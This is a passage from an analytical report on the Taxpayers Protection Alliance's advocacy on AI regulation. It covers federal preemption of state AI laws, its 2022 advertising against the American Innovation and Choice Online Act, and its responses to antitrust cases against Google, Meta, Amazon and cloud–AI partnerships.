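Frazier and Thierer replied that laws on fraud, discrimination, defective products and consumer protection would still have applied to AI, and that a state worried about biased lending could have strengthened its rules for all automated decisions. They also pointed out that Congress had overridden state telecommunications rules in 1996 and internet taxes in 1998 without replacing them with equivalent federal rules.

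Their answer works for harms that general law already covers. A ban on fake sexual images could probably have survived if it covered images made by any method, although Frazier and Thierer conceded that courts would have to settle unclear cases. But the opponents were right about duties that have no general equivalent, such as a frontier developer's duty to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. A state could not have enforced that duty for ten years, and the House version contained no federal substitute.

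### The executive order and Blackburn's draft

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez (2025) of the Center for American Progress, which opposed the idea. On 21 November TPA sent the White House a one-page paper asking it to work with Congress on a single standard in statute (*TPA Presses White House for Consistent Federal AI Standard in New One-Pager*, 2025). The defence bill attempt also failed. It won no Democratic support, and Blackburn and Senator Josh Hawley, both Republicans, criticised it, according to a news article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

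President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on 11 December, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list problematic ones, and threatened to restrict some federal grants to states that had them. By mid-June 2026 the Justice Department had moved to join xAI's case against Colorado, but the Associated Press found no indication that the administration had sued a state under the order or withheld money.

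TPA's response in *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI* (2025) was more critical than its general position would suggest. It welcomed the task force but objected to the threat over grants, calling it a "worrisome weaponization". It feared that new powers for the Federal Trade Commission to judge whether AI outputs were truthful would endanger free speech. It also warned the administration not to stretch the Dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts use to strike down state laws that unduly burden trade between states. TPA said that some of the state laws it disliked were constitutional without an act of Congress.

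AI companies would presumably benefit from a broad legal attack on state laws, so this caution is some evidence that TPA does not simply repeat what its donors want. The caution is harder to reconcile with TPA's defence of the moratorium. The Senate version also used federal money to pressure states, and Williams did not object to that in July. TPA could argue that Congress has more right than a president to attach conditions to grants, but it did not do so in either statement.

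TPA does not support every bill that promises uniform rules. Its clearest rejection of one came in March 2026, when Blackburn released a 291-page draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. In *TPA Urges National AI Standard Without Red Tape* (2026), Williams said that the draft "utterly fails" to provide light-touch rules. TPA objected to ending Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post, and to a vague "duty of care" requiring platforms to prevent harm to children.

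In the same statement, Williams wrongly said that New York legislation would make it illegal for consumers to research whether to see a doctor or lawyer. He was presumably referring to S7263, which targets developers and would not make such research illegal for consumers.

### What TPA's national standard would contain

TPA's positions on AI regulation seem incompatible. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues thought it was "still very early to advocate for comprehensive AI regulation" and wanted government to address only problems that had proved unsolvable without it. Nine months later, TPA was calling for a "comprehensive law" from Congress. Williams's July article partly explains the change, because he wanted Congress to stop the states first and write the rules later. TPA's response to the White House's proposals describes those rules more clearly.

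Two days after Blackburn's draft appeared, the administration published *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). McGarry called it a "worthy blueprint". The parts he praised were:

- preemption of state AI laws that impose undue burdens;
- "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test products under relaxed rules;
- faster permits for AI infrastructure;
- no new federal AI regulator, with existing agencies handling AI in their own fields;
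- a declaration that training AI on copyrighted material is legal;
- a way for people to seek redress if the government censors AI platforms.

McGarry objected to the framework's proposals on parental controls and age checks, partly because proving that someone is a child's parent would mean collecting intrusive data.

Almost nothing on this list would require an AI developer to do anything, and several items restrict government instead. TPA can consistently want a standard now and think detailed rules are premature, because its standard contains very few such rules. But "national standard" is a misleading name for this position. Most readers would expect a standard to replace fifty sets of duties with one, while TPA would replace most of those duties with existing law.

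The framework would leave states more power than critics of the House moratorium had feared. States could still enforce general laws that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers, and could decide how their own agencies used AI, according to Biometric Update. They would also keep control over zoning for data centres. TPA has complained about local zoning rules that keep data centres out, but McGarry did not mention this part of the framework.

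### TPA and its allies

Many free-market organisations and trade associations share most of TPA's arguments for preemption. On 28 January 2026, 43 of them, including TPA, the R Street Institute, Americans for Tax Reform, the Council for Citizens Against Government Waste and NetChoice, signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to Congress. The signers argued that a patchwork of state laws raises prices and hurts startups most. They asked for temporary preemption while Congress wrote a lasting framework, but did not say how long it should last or which state laws it should cover.

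Some of the signers have ties to TPA. Leamer, one of its board members, signed for Build American AI, and Williams and Savickas previously worked for allied groups. But many signers have no known tie to TPA, and groups with the same view of markets could easily reach the same conclusion.

TPA's allies differ more in timing and emphasis than in aims. Before the vote, Americans for Tax Reform urged the Senate to pass the moratorium. R Street did much of the detailed work on its text, and TPA has relied on R Street's Adam Thierer. Londoño cited him on the dangers of state rules, and McGarry quoted him at length in arguing against Blackburn's draft. In a March 2026 report, Citizens Against Government Waste proposed overriding state laws that conflict with a federal framework. That is narrower than the House moratorium, which would have blocked AI-specific state laws before any framework existed.

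There is no good evidence that TPA changed a federal outcome. The Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously, and TPA's public campaign for it began after the vote. The executive order came three weeks after TPA's one-page paper, but TPA had asked for a statute in that paper, and the order included measures TPA opposed. McGarry noted that the White House's proposal on censorship followed a model TPA had argued for the previous autumn. But Citizens Against Government Waste's *White House Releases Framework for AI* noted that the framework paralleled that group's own report. When several groups ask a sympathetic administration for similar things, it is hard to tell from a resemblance which of them, if any, had an effect.

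### Preemption in Congress in 2026

Democrats were already organising against the White House framework when TPA endorsed it. Five House members introduced a bill to prohibit federal preemption of state AI laws, and Senator Brian Schatz filed a companion bill, according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026).

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a compromise draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This division fits TPA's view that governments should regulate uses. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", in the Washington Examiner's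 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Prominent members of both parties also criticised it.

Later proposals moved further from what TPA wants. In July, Rep. Jay Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a national framework for the riskiest models, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a draft in September that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

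TPA does not appear to have commented on any of these proposals, or on the June 2026 executive order that called for government access to leading models before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement, but one analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, described the resulting arrangements as a licensing system in practice. TPA's apparent silence is notable because it thinks companies should never need permission to release AI, and it had criticised the same administration's order in December.

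TPA also does not seem to have answered Amodei, who in November proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. TPA may have been silent because Londoño, who wrote much of its AI material, had moved to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, where he was still making the argument. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) expected the new Congress to want heavy regulation but thought the threat of a presidential veto could produce a light-touch law instead.

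Congress has still not overridden state AI laws, and the kind of override TPA wants has become less likely. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. Even before the elections, Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need votes from both parties. Democrats will probably demand real duties for AI companies in return for their votes, as the Senate draft already did. TPA may then have to choose between the patchwork it calls an "existential threat" and a national law with the kind of rules it has opposed in the states, a bargain it rejected when Blackburn offered it.

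## The case against antitrust action on technology and AI companies

TPA's most expensive known technology campaign was its 2022 advertising against the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. The bill, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, would have stopped the largest online platforms from unfairly favouring their own products. TPA has since used similar arguments against antitrust action on AI.

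### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

The bill followed a 16-month House investigation of Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple. *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (Sykes, 2022), a Congressional Research Service analysis, lists ten kinds of conduct that it would have prohibited. Regulators would have had to prove material harm to competition for three of them: favouring the platform's own products, limiting other businesses' ability to compete with those products, and applying terms of service unevenly. For the other seven, which covered matters such as the use of data and whether users could uninstall apps, regulators would not have had to prove harm, but a company could have escaped liability by proving there was none. It could also have raised defences based on privacy, security or the working of the platform.

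Most antitrust claims require proof of market power, which usually means a large share of a defined market. The bill relied mainly on size. A May 2022 draft covered a platform only if it had at least 50 million monthly US users or 100,000 business users, and its owner had at least $550 billion in sales or market value or a billion monthly users worldwide. The platform also had to be able to "restrict or materially impede" other businesses' access to their customers or to tools they needed. Sykes noted that this phrase did not come from antitrust case law, so it was unclear how courts would read it.

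### TPA's advertisements and the industry's campaign

On 14 January 2022, shortly before the Senate Judiciary Committee voted on the bill, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2022) announced a "major, digital ad buy" aimed at 17 Republican senators, without giving the cost. Hedger, then TPA's executive director, said the bill would destroy American jobs and let Chinese technology companies pull ahead.

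The targets included Grassley, the bill's co-sponsor, and Ted Cruz, who voted for it in committee despite some concerns. Four other targets, Marsha Blackburn, John Cornyn, Mike Lee and Thom Tillis, voted against it, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026). There is no evidence that the advertisements changed any of their votes.

TPA repeated the China argument in its April campaign, which ran online in 20 states and featured Keith Kellogg, a retired general who had served in the Trump administration. Hedger warned that opening up software systems would expose Americans to cyberattacks from China and Russia. The bill's security defence was meant to address this worry, which is more specific than the loss of technological leadership. TPA did not mention that the bill might also restrain a Chinese company. Sykes listed TikTok, then controlled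 by ByteDance, among the platforms that the May draft could cover.

The biggest wave of advertising began on 26 May, after Klobuchar circulated that draft. Walsh put the opponents' combined spending on this wave at $43.8 million. TPA spent $11 million, a quarter of the total. Only the trade association CCIA spent more, at more than $22 million. The other four groups Walsh named together spent less than TPA: Chamber of Progress, New Democracy, the Consumer Technology Association and NetChoice.

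Other reported totals measure different things. The Wall Street Journal counted $36.4 million in advertising against the bill by June and about $193,000 for it, according to IET's *Big tech spends millions in campaign against antitrust bill*. Walsh's figure is probably higher because it includes airtime booked into July. The "almost $95 million" reported in *Big tech spent $95 million* (Edgerton and Birnbaum, 2022) is what Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups had spent on lobbying since 2021.

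Supporters of the bill treated TPA as part of the industry. The Tech Oversight Project (2022) listed it among "front groups" funded by Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. Of those four, only Google and Amazon are known donors to TPA, and their money may not have paid for the advertisements.

The bill died in December 2022 without a floor vote in either chamber, as The Hill's *Big Tech bills left out of sweeping government spending bill* reported. CCIA's campaign, Don't Break What Works (2022), said the sponsors never had the 60 votes needed in the Senate. Supporters insisted the votes were there and blamed Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, according to HuffPost's *Big Tech And Its Congressional Allies Kill Most — But Not All* (2022). Schumer had told donors in July that the votes were not there, but without a roll call neither side can prove its case. TPA's contribution is even harder to isolate,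 since CCIA spent twice as much on advertising and the companies lobbied directly.

### The bill's return in 2026

Grassley and Klobuchar reintroduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act on 10 June 2026, after a 2023 version failed to pass. The bill covers platforms whose owners average at least $175 billion in annual revenue and that reach at least 34 per cent of Americans over 12. TPA responded the next day in *Taxpayer Watchdog Slams Reintroduction of American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026). McGarry, TPA's research director, compared the bill to a baseball rule that would make every division leader start games five runs down. He argued that the platforms' only offence was their size and that they had grown by serving customers well.

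The comparison leaves out the reason for the bill, which is that these companies compete in marketplaces they run. A team that employed the umpires would be a closer comparison. The sponsors' fact sheet, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)*, says that a company's size may trigger the law but its liability depends on what it does.

McGarry also said that self-preferencing saves people time by putting popular products at the top of search results. But if a platform's own product is the most popular, a neutral ranking would put it there anyway. His point about app stores is better, because restrictions on installing software from elsewhere keep out some malware, and users would be harmed if a court misjudged which restrictions were necessary.

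Williams and more than 30 others, including the leading antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, made a more careful case in a letter published as ITIF's *Opposition to the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (S.4746)* (2026). They objected that for most of the listed practices a company would have to prove that it was not harming competition, and that the defences were too narrow. This is a fair criticism of the bill's design, since proving a negative is hard and a cautious company might drop a useful feature instead of trying.

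The signers also cited AI as proof that digital markets are thriving, and warned that similar European rules had delayed AI products. They put the cost of delays at $109,000 to $375,000 a year for each small technology firm in the EU and UK, based on a survey by the Association for Competitive Technology, which also signed the letter. Some AI companies may not see the bill as a threat. It would not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, whose revenues are far below the threshold, and Replit, which makes AI coding tools, endorsed it.

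### The joint statement and the FTC's study of AI partnerships

Competition authorities were by then worried about AI itself. On 23 July 2024 the heads of the European, British and two American authorities signed the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). The American signers were Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department and Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to a summary by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, their main concerns were that a few firms might control key inputs, such as chips and computing power, and that already dominant companies might extend their power into AI and use partnerships to co-opt potential rivals.

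The FTC was already studying such partnerships. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their deals, and its staff published a report a year later. In these deals, a cloud company invested in an AI developer, which agreed to spend much of the money on that company's computing services. Some cloud companies also gained a share of the developer's revenue or a say in some of its decisions. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about businesses they competed with. The report did not find that anyone had broken the law.

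In its March 2025 comments, TPA attacked the joint statement but did not mention the study. Williams and colleagues argued that people who feared Google would become too dominant were ignoring the "intense competition" in AI and the "wild successes" of newcomers such as OpenAI. They asked the Trump administration to abandon the statement. Their source was an earlier article, McGarry's *Global Regulators Want To Hamstring AI Innovation* (2024). In a passage that the Competitive Enterprise Institute reproduced, McGarry said that Google was racing to keep its search engine ahead of AI products such as Perplexity, so hampering innovation would only protect the incumbents.

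The statement created no legal duties, so abandoning it would have had little direct effect. Britain's competition authority, the CMA (2024), said that signing the statement did not change how it reviewed AI partnerships. The CMA later closed its inquiries into Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Inflection and Amazon's deal with Anthropic without ordering changes.

### How independent OpenAI was

TPA was right about competition between models. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said there were "at least five frontier AI labs" and that they overtook one another on some benchmark every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Baasch was arguing against intervention, but the evidence supports him. The strongest public models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and two of those companies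 were founded in 2015 or later.

OpenAI is an awkward example of a newcomer succeeding against the incumbents, because Microsoft, one of those incumbents, funded much of its rise. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by the time TPA wrote, and had been its exclusive cloud provider until two months earlier. Under new terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic, the other leading newcomer, took money from Amazon and Google and uses both companies' chips, although Google's models compete with Anthropic's.

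The enforcers worry that a supplier in this position could favour its own models by charging a rival more or making it wait for computing power. TPA's example does not address this concern, since a company can succeed and still depend on its supplier. But dependence on one supplier has been weakening. The October 2025 terms ended Microsoft's right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts, and within a week OpenAI had agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. In November, Microsoft and Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, said they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic.

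Developers that can choose between suppliers are harder to exploit, even if the same few suppliers appear in every deal. Evidence that a cloud company had cut off or overcharged a rival developer would strengthen the enforcers' case far more than these contracts do. Until such evidence emerges, the facts better support monitoring the partnerships than breaking them up.

### Google, Meta and Amazon in court

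Newcomers also need a way to reach users, a central issue in the Google search case. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search through distribution agreements with hardware companies. *TPA Responds to the Ruling on the DOJ Lawsuit Against Google* (Zupkus, 2024) includes Hedger's reply that the court had defined the market too narrowly by leaving out AI tools and other alternatives. Hedger compared the agreements to the fees that brands pay shops for good shelf space.

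The Justice Department then asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop investing in AI ventures. Williams called the investment ban "an all-out assault on American innovation" in *Taxpayer Watchdog Slams Justice Department’s Antitrust Overreach in Google Case* (2024). He had a good argument, because the ban would have cut off a source of funding for Google's competitors. Anthropic, in which Google had invested, also objected, and the department dropped the proposed ban in March 2025.

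Mehta refused to break up Google in September 2025. The rise of generative AI as a potential rival played a key part in the ruling, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025). Hedger had argued something close to this. But according to the Department of Justice, Mehta also banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for Google's Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. Both orders could help AI companies trying to get their products onto phones. In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google was an illegal monopolist in advertising technology, though a critic in Tech Policy Press' *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You Too* complained that her remedies would leave Google's dominance intact.

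TPA's side did better in the FTC's case against Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had failed to prove its claim (Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge*, 2025). He put TikTok and YouTube in the same market as Facebook and Instagram, and found that the FTC had not shown that Meta was still a monopoly, if it ever had been one (Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*). When the FTC appealed in January 2026, TPA urged President Trump to intervene. Its statement, *Taxpayer Watchdog Criticizes FTC’s Appeal in Meta Case* (2026), said the judge had ruled that the deals "had not violated the law". That overstates the ruling, which depended on Meta's market position at the time of the decision.

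The FTC's main case against Amazon is unresolved. According to the FTC, Khan said in 2023 that Amazon used "punitive and coercive tactics" to keep its monopolies. Hedger replied in *Consumer Group Slams Frivolous, Ideological FTC Suit Against Amazon* (2023) that Amazon had only about ten per cent of retail sales and trailed Walmart. This is a strong reply if physical and online shops belong in one market, but the FTC's case concerns narrower online markets.

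TPA has also criticised Republican enforcers. In *Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Greater Restraint Amid Rising Antitrust Scrutiny* (2025), it asked Trump's Justice Department and FTC to end their cases against Amazon, Apple, Google and others. TPA timed the appeal to the start of Amazon's Prime Day sale and praised the sale's low prices. McGarry accused both agencies of borrowing from their progressive predecessors, according to The Daily Economy's *David B. McGarry*. TPA's criticism of both parties' enforcers suggests that it is not simply partisan, but can't show whether donors influence its position, because Google and Amazon were defendants under both administrations.

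### Fraud and market structure

TPA accepts that the FTC should act against AI-assisted fraud, but it opposes action on the structure of the AI market. This fits its preference for rules against proven harm, because fraud has identifiable victims, while the harm from a partnership is usually only predicted.

The Google search case does not fit this distinction neatly. The government sued under an 1890 law, and after a trial a judge found that Google's contracts were illegal and had let it charge advertisers inflated prices. TPA called the litigation "frivolous" anyway. The letter that Williams signed in June 2026 then cited the government's victories over Google as a reason Congress did not need a new law. The signers took no position on the merits of those cases, but TPA already had. It is hard to argue that existing antitrust law is sufficient while opposing its use in the government's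 most successful cases.

Enforcers are also starting to blur the line between antitrust and consumer protection. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in 2025, said in a speech that the future of "America First antitrust" lay in using consumer protection powers (Ferguson). In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon, alleging that it secretly inflated prices in its advertising auctions. ITIF's *FTC’s Latest Amazon Lawsuit Shows Misplaced Enforcement Priorities* (2026) criticised the suit, noting that Amazon had already paid $2.5 billion to settle an earlier consumer protection case. The new suit accuses Amazon of deceiving its customers, so TPA could not oppose it merely by saying that the government was punishing success.
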